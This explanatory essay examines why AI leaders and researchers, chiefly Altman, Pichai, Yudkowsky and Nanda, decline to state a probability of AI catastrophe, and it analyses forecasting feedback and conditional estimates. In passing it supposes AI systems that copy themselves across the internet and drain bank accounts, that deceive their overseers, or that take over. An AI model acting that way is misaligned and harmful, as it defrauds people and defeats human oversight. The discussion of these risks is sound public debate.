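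If the company waits, it loses sales, users go without whatever good the model would have done, and a less careful rival may get ahead. Altman raised this last risk in 2023, when he warned that other developers wouldn't adopt some of OpenAI's safety limits. Each of these increases C, the loss from waiting, and moves the company down the table, towards the rows where the numbers matter.

Altman could fairly point out that the quantity in brackets isn't p(doom). A person could think AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity and still see no point in delaying a particular model if the delay wouldn't reduce that risk. So he is right that a company can't use an overall rating to decide when to release a model. But the company still needs to know how much safer three months of testing would make the model, and that probability may be just as hard to estimate.

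A company can adopt a rule to avoid repeating this calculation for every model. Before GPT-4 came out, Altman's rule was that OpenAI would release it when "confident" that it could do so safely. But confidence is also a judgment of probability, and how confident a company should be depends on what could go wrong. A 99% chance that nothing goes wrong is high enough for a spelling checker but far too low for a system that might help someone start a pandemic.

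Altman came close to saying this himself. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler whether it should be legal to release an AI agent that nobody owns or can trace, he called it "a question of thresholds". His example of an agent that might need oversight was one that could, "with serious probability", copy itself across the internet and empty people's bank accounts. He didn't say what probability would count as serious, but his answer depended on how likely the harm was.

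By asking how to navigate safely, Altman also assumes that somebody will build powerful AI. Many people might accept building it at a 2% risk, but nearly everybody would want to stop at 90%, so the decision whether to build it depends heavily on which of his three numbers is right. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed a useful figure called the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Altman could state a limit like this without estimating the actual risk. The public would then know how much risk he thinks is worth taking, which they can't learn from "big enough to take seriously".

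### Possible motives

Altman may simply believe that rating doom is pointless. He often replaces other people's questions with his own, which supports this. He also sometimes has no view on a subject, as when Cowen asked him about life on the moons of Saturn and he said he had no opinion.

But Altman often talks about the future of AI in probabilities. In the same interview he put "almost no probability mass" on a future in which AI does everything and human life has lost its meaning, and "a significant probability" on large changes to the social contract. He also guessed that 30% of the world's people might be using ChatGPT every week within a year. Fortune (2025) also reports that he told the newspaper Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no AI models that can do things humans can't. If he can say that a future without meaning has almost no chance of happening, he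 could presumably say whether extinction is more likely than that.

Fear of a grim headline doesn't fully explain his silence either. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people worldwide kill themselves each week. He reasoned that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it first, and said, "We probably didn't save their lives" (Fortune, 2025). Few executives would volunteer such an estimate about their own product, but it was easier to make than a p(doom) estimate because he could start from a known number of deaths.

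Altman may avoid giving a number because of how investors would react, though he has freely said "lights-out for all of us", which is at least as alarming to an investor as "5%". In 2023 he said he wouldn't take OpenAI public any time soon, because a company with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably make decisions "that public market investors would view very strangely". A company that sells shares to the public also has legal reasons to be careful about what it predicts.

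Others in the industry have given numbers. Emmett Shear, who replaced Altman for a few days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him, has put the risk at 5 to 50%. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and longtime critic of the industry, told Handelsblatt (2026) that the AI companies themselves put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%, depending on whom you ask. However, reporters would treat a figure from Altman as OpenAI's official view.

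Altman's positions on regulation give him reasons to avoid both high and low numbers. At MIT he welcomed calls within the industry for "reasonable caution" rather than acting out of fear, but a high p(doom) would strengthen the case for much stricter rules. A low one would make it harder to explain why he urged Congress in 2023 to license the most powerful models.

The best evidence of message discipline is from the G20 summit in September 2026, where Altman told Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, "We are the pragmatic centrists." He said the centrists wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism". Axios called this a new phrase that its readers would hear again, which suggests that OpenAI had prepared it. Altman, like Hassabis, can stay in the center more easily without giving a number. Still, prepared wording can be sincere, and Altman had declined to give a number at MIT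 more than two years earlier.

Altman also has reason to fear how some people might react to talk of extinction. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, a man who believed that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction attacked him with a petrol bomb in 2026. The bomb got no further than a driveway gate. The attack might make Altman more careful, but it can't explain his first refusal, in 2024.

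Critics accuse Altman and his rivals of raising AI's dangers only when it suits them. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI founders kept telling people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed it. On this view, Altman talks about catastrophe when it makes his company look important and backs away when someone asks for details. This is an inference from the pattern of his statements, and nothing he has said confirms it.

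Altman can be read more sympathetically, because he keeps raising the danger when he could say nothing. He also doesn't reassure people about everything. At MIT he said it annoyed him when people who work on AI claim with a straight face that it will never eliminate any jobs. One commenter on an AI safety forum considered whether Altman was lying and tentatively decided that he was sincere and just didn't think alignment was very hard. If so, his p(doom) may be fairly low, and he may worry that saying so would make people careless.

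Even on this reading, his refusal doesn't meet his own standard. He told Time that companies like his have a responsibility to educate policymakers and the public about "what we think may happen", and that it is then up to institutions and civil society to work out what society wants. A government deciding whether to allow a technology that might kill everyone needs to know whether the people building it think the chance is nearer 2% or 90%.

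## Sundar Pichai: high risk, offset by how people respond

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and is Demis Hassabis's boss. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in June 2025, he didn't give a number either, but he explained more of his thinking than Hassabis or Altman has. He believes the risk is high and that people will reduce it once they see how high it is.

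### "The underlying risk is actually pretty high"

Lex Fridman interviewed Pichai a month before he interviewed Hassabis. In the "P(doom)" chapter of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman asks for the probability that AGI, and after it superintelligence, destroys human civilization. He gives his own estimate as about 10%.

Pichai said the subject comes up once in a while in Google's micro kitchens, the snack areas in its offices. Drawing on his experience of running a large company, he said an organization can achieve pretty much anything if its people have the same incentives. Humanity is much harder to organize, he said, but "if p(doom) is actually high, at some point, all of humanity is aligned" in preventing it. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem, and it made him optimistic even though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

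This last remark appears twice in the transcript, in conflicting versions. In the highlights at the start of the episode, Pichai appears to say "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He probably broke off after "mean" and began a new sentence, and the transcriber ran the two together. He then said he nevertheless had a lot of faith in humanity, which makes sense only if he thinks the risk is high. PPC Land (2025), a trade publication, also reported that he considered the risk high.

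Pichai thinks the chance of catastrophe is high if people carry on as they are, but low enough for optimism once he accounts for how they are likely to react. He didn't give a number for either probability. Fridman called the answer "really, really well put" and didn't ask for one.

Fridman suggested people should also consider p(doom) without AI, since AI might help humanity survive its other problems, and Pichai agreed. This comparison also requires numbers. Suppose other dangers have a 6% chance of destroying civilization this century and AI would halve that chance. If survival were all that mattered, AI would be worth building only if it added less than about three percentage points of risk. A "pretty high" risk would far exceed that unless people's response removed most of it.

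Pichai had raised the possibility of catastrophe before. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity at some point "loses control of the technology it's developing". The program then narrowed this in a voice-over to control over disinformation and fake images. When the newsletter surveyed the heads of the biggest technology companies in late 2024, most dismissed the risk of extinction or avoided the subject, and only Elon Musk had explicitly said AI posed such a risk. Pichai's answer to Fridman was unusually frank by comparison, and he would hardly have volunteered "pretty high" if he only wanted to protect Google's image.

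In late 2025, Pichai told the BBC that no company would be immune if the boom in AI investment collapsed, as is clear from Jeffrey's *Sundar Pichai says AI boom shows irrational investment*. That warning was about investment, so it doesn't belong with the statements above, although Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes ‘Nobody Is Safe’ from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC* reports it as a warning about the existential dangers of AI.

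Pichai returned to the danger itself in October 2026, in *Sundar Pichai*, an interview with Kantrowitz for the Big Technology podcast. He said that it was "reasonable to be worried" and that there were "clear gaps" in alignment research. He wanted the industry to develop common safety standards and have independent evaluators check its models, as auditors check a company's accounts, and he expected regulation to play a role. Kantrowitz asked about the dangers of self-improving AI systems but didn't ask for a p(doom), and Pichai didn't volunteer one.

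### Can people forecast what they control?

Pichai cited the human response to explain his optimism, not as a reason for withholding a number. Other people do give it as a reason. They argue that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet, so it makes little sense to put odds on it.

One critic on LessWrong argued in 2026 that p(doom) is fatalistic as well as vague. A spectator can reasonably bet on a match, but the players should think about how to win it. Stating the odds can also change them. The critic imagined telling his wife that they had an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. She might take this as a sign that he wasn't committed and answer with 14%, and if they kept going they could talk themselves into a divorce. Similarly, a company leader who predicts that rivals will never slow down tells them not to expect restraint from him.

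The critic also complained about low p(doom)s that already assume humanity will slow down. A number from Pichai could easily have this problem. If he said "5%", few people would realize that he was counting on them to act to reduce the risk.

The usual reply is that a forecast can include what people are likely to do. A forecast of next year's road deaths, for example, assumes that drivers will brake when they see an obstacle. It is meaningful even though drivers have a choice, and it gives them no reason to stop braking. Likewise, a person can put p(doom) at 14% partly because they expect governments to act, and still campaign for them to do so.

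Another reply is that one person's choices barely affect the total. A commenter on LessWrong guessed that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices. If so, his forecast is almost entirely about what other people will do, and he can make it much as he would forecast an election he votes in.

This answers the worry about forecasting your own decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions are unimportant. Changing the risk of extinction by even 0.01 percentage points would change the expected number of deaths by 800,000. And if millions of people decide that their own effort is too small to matter, the combined effect may be large. The reply is also much weaker for Pichai than for an ordinary person, because he decides how a leading AI company behaves.

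### When a forecast changes the outcome

The harder problem is that people may react to the forecast itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 50% chance of destroying civilization if nobody responds to the danger. A worldwide response would remove 90% of that risk, leaving 5%. If people believe that the danger is 50%, there is an 80% chance that they will respond. A forecaster who takes all this into account would calculate

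0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

The forecaster then announces 14%. People find this much less frightening than 50% and relax, so the chance of a response falls to 20%. The risk becomes

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%.

The forecast stopped being accurate once people heard it. Announcing 41% instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the higher figure would alarm people, make a response more likely and bring the risk back down.

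But a forecast can stay accurate after people hear it. Suppose the chance that people respond rises in a straight line, from 20% when the forecaster announces 14% to 80% when the forecaster announces 50%.

| Announced p(doom) | Chance of a response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | 41% |
| 29.4% | 45.7% | 29.4% |
| 41% | 65% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 14% |

Along this line, an announcement of *a* percent produces a risk of 41 − 0.75 × (*a* − 14) percent. Setting this equal to *a* gives about 29.4%, so the forecaster can announce 29% and still be right after people react. In 1954, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, similarly showed that a pollster can in principle publish a correct election prediction even if some voters change their minds after reading it.

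This works only if people's reactions change gradually. Suppose instead that everybody responds to an announced risk of 20% or more and nobody responds to a lower one. The actual risk would then be 5% after any announcement of 20% or more and 50% after any lower one, so no single number could be right. The forecaster could still say that the risk is 50% without a response and 5% with one, and both statements would stay true however people reacted.

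Feedback therefore makes a public p(doom) harder to state but not meaningless, and it gives Pichai little reason to withhold one. A figure from him would make headlines, but it is very unlikely to cut the chance of a worldwide response from 80% to 20%. In the invented example, changing that chance by two percentage points would change the risk by only 0.9 points. He could allow for such a small change by saying "roughly". Or he could give two conditional probabilities, one if the world responds and one if it doesn't, which would suit his view better than a single number.

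Giving two figures would also show how much his estimate depends on his faith in humanity. With a 50% underlying risk and an 80% chance of a response, p(doom) is 14% if the response removes nine-tenths of the danger, but 30% if it removes half. Pichai told Fridman that people will try, because a high enough danger would eventually unite them. He said only one thing about whether they will succeed, which was that humanity can solve any problem if it "collectively puts their mind" to it.

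### Will people act in time?

The protection of the ozone layer is a good example of humanity uniting against a danger like this, though Pichai didn't give an example himself. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Once the danger was plain, governments moved much faster, as Pichai would predict, and two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

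However, the world had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, and the damage was reversible. Manufacturers could also afford to replace the gases with other chemicals. An AI company that gives up its most capable model has no harmless substitute for it, and a loss of control might leave no time for a treaty.

The early history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once that was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. Both governments knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how destructive the weapons were, yet by the mid-1980s there were more than 60,000 warheads, most of them American or Soviet. Later treaties cut the number sharply, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the response wasn't a complete failure.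 But the cuts came after decades in which a war could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

AI looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because a company or country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. People can agree that the danger is high and still each want someone else to slow down. Pichai draws a comparison with a large organization, where the chief executive can change employees' incentives, but humanity has no one in that role. The best evidence for his optimism would be rival developers giving up something valuable before a disaster, under an agreement that lets them check each other's compliance.

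Pichai's own record is mixed. In March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most advanced systems for at least six months. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Pichai would not commit to a pause. He could reasonably say that the danger was not yet high enough to unite everybody, or that a pause by Google alone would only have helped its competitors. But every developer can give the second reason at any level of danger, and no one will pause if they all do.

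By October 2026 he had a clearer idea of what the response should be. The independent evaluators he described to Kantrowitz could do some of the checking that an agreement between rivals would need. He also said that Google had taken longer than usual to release its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, because of its capabilities, a small example of a company accepting a delay for safety. But he called common standards and independent evaluation the "next natural steps", so much of the response he was counting on in 2025 had not happened yet. In the same interview he said of competing at the frontier of AI, "We won't do it any other way."

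He may think there is still plenty of time. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, a follow-up to the interview, highlights his view that the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without human help. It also quotes him saying that Google's computing power today results from decisions he made in 2024. He wants companies to dedicate more of their computing power to safety. If capacity takes two years to build, a company that becomes alarmed tomorrow would have to take computers from other work, and the pressure not to do so would be greatest when its rivals were close behind.

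His argument also depends on people knowing about the danger, since they respond to the risk they believe they face. If p(doom) is high and the public thinks it is low, his account gives no reason to expect people to act until something goes badly wrong. Pichai could help inform them by saying how high he thinks the risk is, and few people are better placed to do so.

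## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Neel Nanda: worried researchers who reject the question

Hassabis, Altman and Pichai all run companies that build advanced AI, so a listener may suspect that they avoid a number to protect their business. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants those companies to stop building it. He co-founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and he has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. He also wishes people would stop asking each other for their p(doom).

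Yudkowsky is clearly not refusing because he thinks the danger is small. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement of MIRI's case released a month earlier, MIRI's research scientists predict that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". They attach no probability to this. The LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* defends the book's confidence and invites anyone who would rather say "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" to argue for that version in public.

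### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky distrusted invented probabilities long before p(doom) became popular. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he advised against "using non-numerical procedures to create what appear to be numerical probabilities". That advice applies to a person who says "40%" because of a feeling of dread, but not to an insurer who calculates the risk of a house fire from the number of past fires.

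Yudkowsky thinks the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty, but that people often can't do the calculations. Someone trying to catch a flying ball does better relying on the brain's built-in skill than calculating the probabilities of where it will land. And someone who translates a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" shouldn't expect such events to happen once in a thousand times, because people aren't that well calibrated.

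His main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up. Physicists had published papers arguing that it couldn't destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes put at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on those papers being wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on the collider destroying the world if they were. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least 1 in a million.

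Yudkowsky agreed that the papers might be wrong. He objected to the numbers because he thought the speaker would have given the same ones whatever the physicists had published. Any new paper might be wrong too, so no amount of research could have lowered the estimate. Instead, he wanted people to debate whether to adopt a general rule banning physics experiments unless people can be absolutely certain they are safe.

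Yudkowsky put a 75% probability on his claim about the speaker, apparently as a joke. One reader got the joke but still found the number useful, because without it they would have guessed that he felt more strongly.

His criticism of the collider estimate applies to only some p(doom)s. A person who would say 20% whatever researchers discovered about AI is making the speaker's mistake. But an estimate that would fall if somebody found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals does respond to evidence, even if it began as a feeling.

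The comparison with catching a ball is also weaker for AI. A fielder's instincts come from thousands of catches, whereas nobody has practice at surviving superintelligence. Gut feelings about it are as untrained as percentages, so saying "probably", which already expresses a rough probability, is no safer than saying "70%". Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that it is meaningful to say humanity "probably won't" land on Mars before 2050, even if the experts who think so have no mathematical model.

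Yudkowsky accepts that numbers can expose contradictions, and he found one in his own views. He said a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider did. But he admitted that he couldn't make a million statements as well supported as the claim that the collider would not destroy the world and be wrong only about once. By that test, the collider should have alarmed him more than the machine. He left the contradiction unresolved because changing one belief to fit another makes them consistent without making either accurate. This is reasonable, but he would have had trouble noticing the contradiction without the numbers.

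### What a total leaves out

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a later thread in which he criticizes p(doom) specifically. One complaint is that a useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do. His own view shows why. If only superintelligence could cause doom, then

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom | someone builds it).

The title of Yudkowsky's book implies that the chance of doom is close to 100% if anybody builds superintelligence before people know how to control it. His p(doom) would then be roughly the chance that somebody does so, which is mainly a forecast about politics. He is campaigning to lower that chance, and a listener would learn very little from the number about his view of the technology.

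He also warns that people with the same number "may have wildly different models". Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and that it would certainly kill everyone. Ben is certain someone will build it and thinks there is a 30% chance it would kill everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 30%, but Anna thinks the only hope is never to build it, while Ben has good reason to fund alignment research. If they share only these numbers, they will probably think they agree, and so understand each other less well than before.

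Anna and Ben could avoid this by asking each other why. The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that a number is a good way to start a conversation about someone's reasons. Yudkowsky's complaint applies to people who stop at the number. A commenter who avoids putting numbers in their own LessWrong posts says people do this all the time, with about half of the replies discussing the number and ignoring the point of the post.

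Yudkowsky's most personal reason is that he doesn't think in percentages. He describes p(doom)s as "pretty rough log-odds", and says that forcing intuitions into those terms "may do violence to your own mind". Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each step up the scale multiplies the odds by the same amount. If a feeling of dread corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in favor of doom (90%) but could be off by a factor of ten either way, the odds could be anywhere between 0.9 to 1 (47%) and 90 to 1 (99%), a range that someone who reports only "90%" leaves out.

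But the public would still learn a lot from a range of 47 to 99%. Another commenter wrote that they had never seen Yudkowsky explain at length why numbers make thinking harder, and that the benefits of giving numbers, such as checking several estimates against each other, seemed to outweigh the drawbacks.

He adds that most people lack the basic calibration training they would need to give a meaningful number. In *The Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that if people routinely stated probabilities, everyone could eventually see who predicts well. That works for questions such as what AI will be able to do next year, and people could practice on those first, although good results wouldn't prove that they can also forecast extinction. Lack of training is a better reason for Yudkowsky to discourage the custom than to refuse to give a number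 himself, since he has written about calibration for most of his career.

### Numbers as badges

Yudkowsky objects most harshly to how people use the answers. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading their "insane made-up" AI timelines at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom)s. He compares the number to "some sort of weird astrological sign". People use it to signal which camp they belong to, and he thinks the pressure to belong makes it harder for them to think about the facts.

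Yudkowsky's refusal is more credible because he objects to trading timelines as well as p(doom)s, whereas Hassabis gives odds on when AGI will arrive but not on doom. Yudkowsky was also making a similar argument in 2008, so he can't have invented it as an excuse when journalists began asking for p(doom)s.

A commenter called 1a3orn gives an example of the sorting in which people with a high p(doom) tell each other to ignore anyone whose number is too low, and people with a low one do the reverse. 1a3orn calls this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Each group loses the members who disagree most, and those who remain hear fewer objections.

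Numbers make such sorting easy, but people also do it without them. Altman sorted people into three camps without mentioning a probability when he placed OpenAI among the "pragmatic centrists", between "blind optimism" and "doomerism". The camps would probably remain if everyone stopped giving p(doom)s.

Yudkowsky may have helped spread the habit of giving p(doom) numbers. A commenter, Orthonormal, told him that p(doom) was a predictable result of his 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", which described humanity's chances of survival as remote, in terms of log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in those odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". The distinction is sound, because a person can say that a discovery has doubled humanity's odds of survival without knowing whether they were 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 before.

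### Vagueness and double counting

The LessWrong critic who called p(doom) fatalistic also objects that it is vague. He has met people who expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive, perhaps for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about 0%. Killing 99.999% of 8 billion people would actually leave about 80,000 survivors. Most listeners would not expect "0%" to include an outcome in which nearly everyone dies.

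Yudkowsky objects that a figure like "40%" sounds like a measurement of something everybody has already defined. He doesn't mind a vague statement like "I'm worried about AI", because listeners know they haven't learned much from it. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* has no p(doom) for AI for this reason. The commenter had seen people say 45% when they put the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance of an AI takeover at 50%. A casual listener could easily think that 45% was the chance of extinction.

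A speaker who finds the question vague can reasonably ask what the interviewer means, or add a definition, such as "extinction by 2100". Once the term is defined, vagueness is a poor reason not to answer.

Double counting is harder to notice. The critic's example is a crowd guessing the number of beans in a jar. If everyone guesses independently, the high and low errors tend to cancel, and the average is often close to the truth. Suppose the first person writes down 1,000. The next person, an expert on beans, plans to write 5,000 but sees the first guess, decides 5,000 is probably too high, and writes 3,000. This may well be the expert's best estimate, but the average of the two written guesses is 2,000, while the average of the independent ones would have been 3,000. The first person's opinion has counted twice, once in their own guess and again in the expert's.

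The same thing can happen with p(doom). Hinton lowered his estimate to allow for experts who are less worried, so anyone who averages his lower figure with those experts' estimates counts their optimism twice. If many researchers adjust their answers this way, a survey can also make it look as if they reached similar conclusions independently.

Asking people for their independent impressions, and labeling the answers as such, would solve much of the problem. The critic's independent impression would be a p(doom) of 100%, in the sense that he can't describe in concrete terms how the development of superintelligence could go well. Once he allows for his own ignorance, his number is a lot lower. Both answers are honest, but a journalist who printed only one would mislead readers.

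He would rather people exchanged evidence than conclusions. He imagines a born pessimist named Gloomer who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns about a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. He would now give a p(doom) of 90%, but you would have to ask what changed his mind to learn about the discovery that cut his odds of doom by a factor of eleven.

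Suppose you started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and hadn't heard of the technique. If you average your p(doom) with Gloomer's, yours rises to 70%. If you examine his evidence instead and find it as strong as he does, your odds fall to 1 to 11, or about 8%. If you asked only for his number, you would miss the evidence that would have made you more hopeful.

### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The post's author liked this question, with "nothing" allowed as an answer, but found it noticeably harder than p(doom), for which many people already have a rough answer.

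One commenter who answered the question believes that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and that nobody can align superintelligence reliably. If AGI requires far more computing power than today's best models, they think the least that would work is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build it for under $50 million using a few simple ideas, they think perhaps no policy would work. Unlike a figure such as "90%", this answer shows what evidence would change the commenter's mind, since their hopes depend on how much AGI costs to build.

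Other commenters pointed out problems with the wording. 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a United Nations treaty, a rule from American regulators, or something he would magically put into the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. Another commenter noted that there may be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient, because if either of two treaties would prevent extinction, neither is necessary. This commenter suggested asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" instead.

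A deeper problem is that policies usually make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that would bring the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another remembered him saying that he would accept any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find where. To name the minimum policy, you have to decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate how much would remain. So you still need a probability, though at least it now applies to a particular policy.

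One defender of the question thought this was overcomplicated, arguing that someone who asks how to fix a door and is told to replace the hinge doesn't object that a new hinge has only a certain probability of working. A critic answered that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. The critic imagined asking people in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Germany invaded within 50 years of the first two dates but not the third, and I doubt anyone could have named the minimum correctly in any of those years. The critic would rather ask which policies best support peace, and how.

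1a3orn suspected that the question might be more useful for building political coalitions than for understanding how people think AI works, and noted that MIRI now seems to focus on coalitions. If so, Yudkowsky has a practical reason to prefer the question, because it moves the conversation from how worried people are to what they would ban. That motive would be an open one, since MIRI campaigns publicly for a halt.

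### Asking for a conditional probability

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes that people at least separate their overall p(doom) from their p(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". The conditional number depends on how hard superintelligence is to control, while the overall number also depends on how sensibly humanity behaves. Anna would answer 100% to the conditional question and Ben about 30%, so they would see at once that they disagree.

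A commenter objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques. They will use whatever exists by then, and much of the debate is about whether those techniques will be good enough. The answer to the conditional question could therefore greatly overestimate the real risk. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thinks that superintelligence built with present techniques has an 80% chance of causing doom, but that built with better ones it has a 10% chance. If they also think there is a 90% chance that the better techniques will arrive in time, their p(doom), assuming somebody builds superintelligence, is

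0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

The commenter would answer 80% to the conditional question, and expects that people would keep quoting such figures as forecasts of what will actually happen. This danger is real, since even Hubinger's timeframe changed between a newspaper article and its summary. But that is a reason to report the condition along with the number, as the title of Yudkowsky's book already does in its first four words.

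Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked narrower questions in a 2021 survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Unlike p(doom), these questions specify a cause, but "drastically less valuable" could still mean many things.

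Another commenter thought a simpler question would do, calling "What's your P(AI takeover)" a "totally reasonable question." They thought it would be crazy to talk about the risk of a takeover without giving an overall estimate, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. That question names a definite event, though it still needs a date. The commenter said they get the most value in practice from more specific numbers, such as the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts about how AI systems misbehave and a certain plan for dealing with them.

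### Neel Nanda: "I decline to answer that question"

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models to find out why they behave as they do. He hopes this work will help make powerful AI safe. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he replied, "I decline to answer that question". He explained that he was not "particularly confident" in his answer and that the custom of asking for quick estimates "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes the post on X in which Nanda recalled the exchange and said how much he dislikes being asked.

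Like Hassabis's, Nanda's lack of confidence doesn't justify a complete refusal, since he could give a wide range, as the LessWrong post recommends. He also refers to "my answer", which suggests he has one but doesn't want to share it.

Off-the-cuff estimates can change without any new evidence. In an interview discussed in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah, an alignment researcher, put the chance that things would go well at about 90%, counting only the danger of AI systems working against people. He later warned readers not to take this too seriously, because he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording. His estimate of the risk could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference.

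But Shah also doubted that he would have said 70% or 99%. So his risk estimate was very unlikely to be as high as 30% or as low as 1%, and that is useful for listeners to know. He gave a number and explained in a few sentences how little people should rely on it, which is what Nanda fears listeners won't understand.

Nanda works for Hassabis's company, and an employee who gave a high number could embarrass it. This might have influenced him, but there is little evidence that it did. Nanda objects to the custom of asking for a number, which is closer to Yudkowsky's complaint than to Hassabis's, and Yudkowsky has no AI company to protect.

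### When the number doesn't matter

Nanda's more interesting claim is that p(doom) matters less than people think. For somebody deciding whether to work on AI safety, he may well be right. Suppose that a researcher could expect to remove one ten-millionth of the risk of extinction over a career, and that in another career she could expect to save eight lives. With 8 billion people in the world, safety work is the better choice if

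p(doom) × (1 ÷ 10 million) × 8 billion > 8,

which is true when her p(doom) is above 1%. The table also includes a second decision, whether to support a ban on superintelligence. It assumes that she values the possible benefits of AI highly enough to support a ban only if her p(doom) is above 20%. Both thresholds are invented.

| Her p(doom) | Lives saved on average by safety work | Work on safety? | Support a ban? |
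|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | No | No |
| 5% | 40 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 640 | Yes | Yes |

She should make the same career choice at 5%, 30% or 80%, but a different one at 0.1%. She only needs to know whether her p(doom) is above 1%, and any figure Shah said he might have given would settle that.

The total matters even less when she chooses a project. Suppose she thinks that three-quarters of the risk comes from AI systems that deceive their overseers and one-quarter from people who misuse AI. One project would remove 0.1% of the risk from deception, and another would remove 0.2% of the risk from misuse. The first would remove 0.075% of the total risk and the second 0.05%, so she should choose the first whether her p(doom) is 5% or 80%. She needs to know how the risk divides between its causes and how much each project would help, and she can't work out either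 from a single p(doom).

People also don't reliably act on the numbers they give. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that the field's inaction comes less from confidence that AGI will go well than from a vague sense that things will be fine by default. The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, yet most AI research is still not about safety. Asking researchers what they would do differently if the risk were 1% might reveal more than asking for their p(doom).

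But interviewers ask researchers like Nanda on behalf of the public, which has different decisions to make. A researcher with a p(doom) of 5% and one with a p(doom) of 80% might do the same work at Google DeepMind but disagree about whether governments should let the company build superintelligence. Voters can't tell what safety researchers think about that from their choice of career.

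## Paul Christiano: separate odds for separate outcomes

Paul Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's and Nanda's worry about AI, but he is willing to give probabilities. He gives several because he thinks "doom" covers different outcomes. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT. Christiano now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and has sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation since September 2026.

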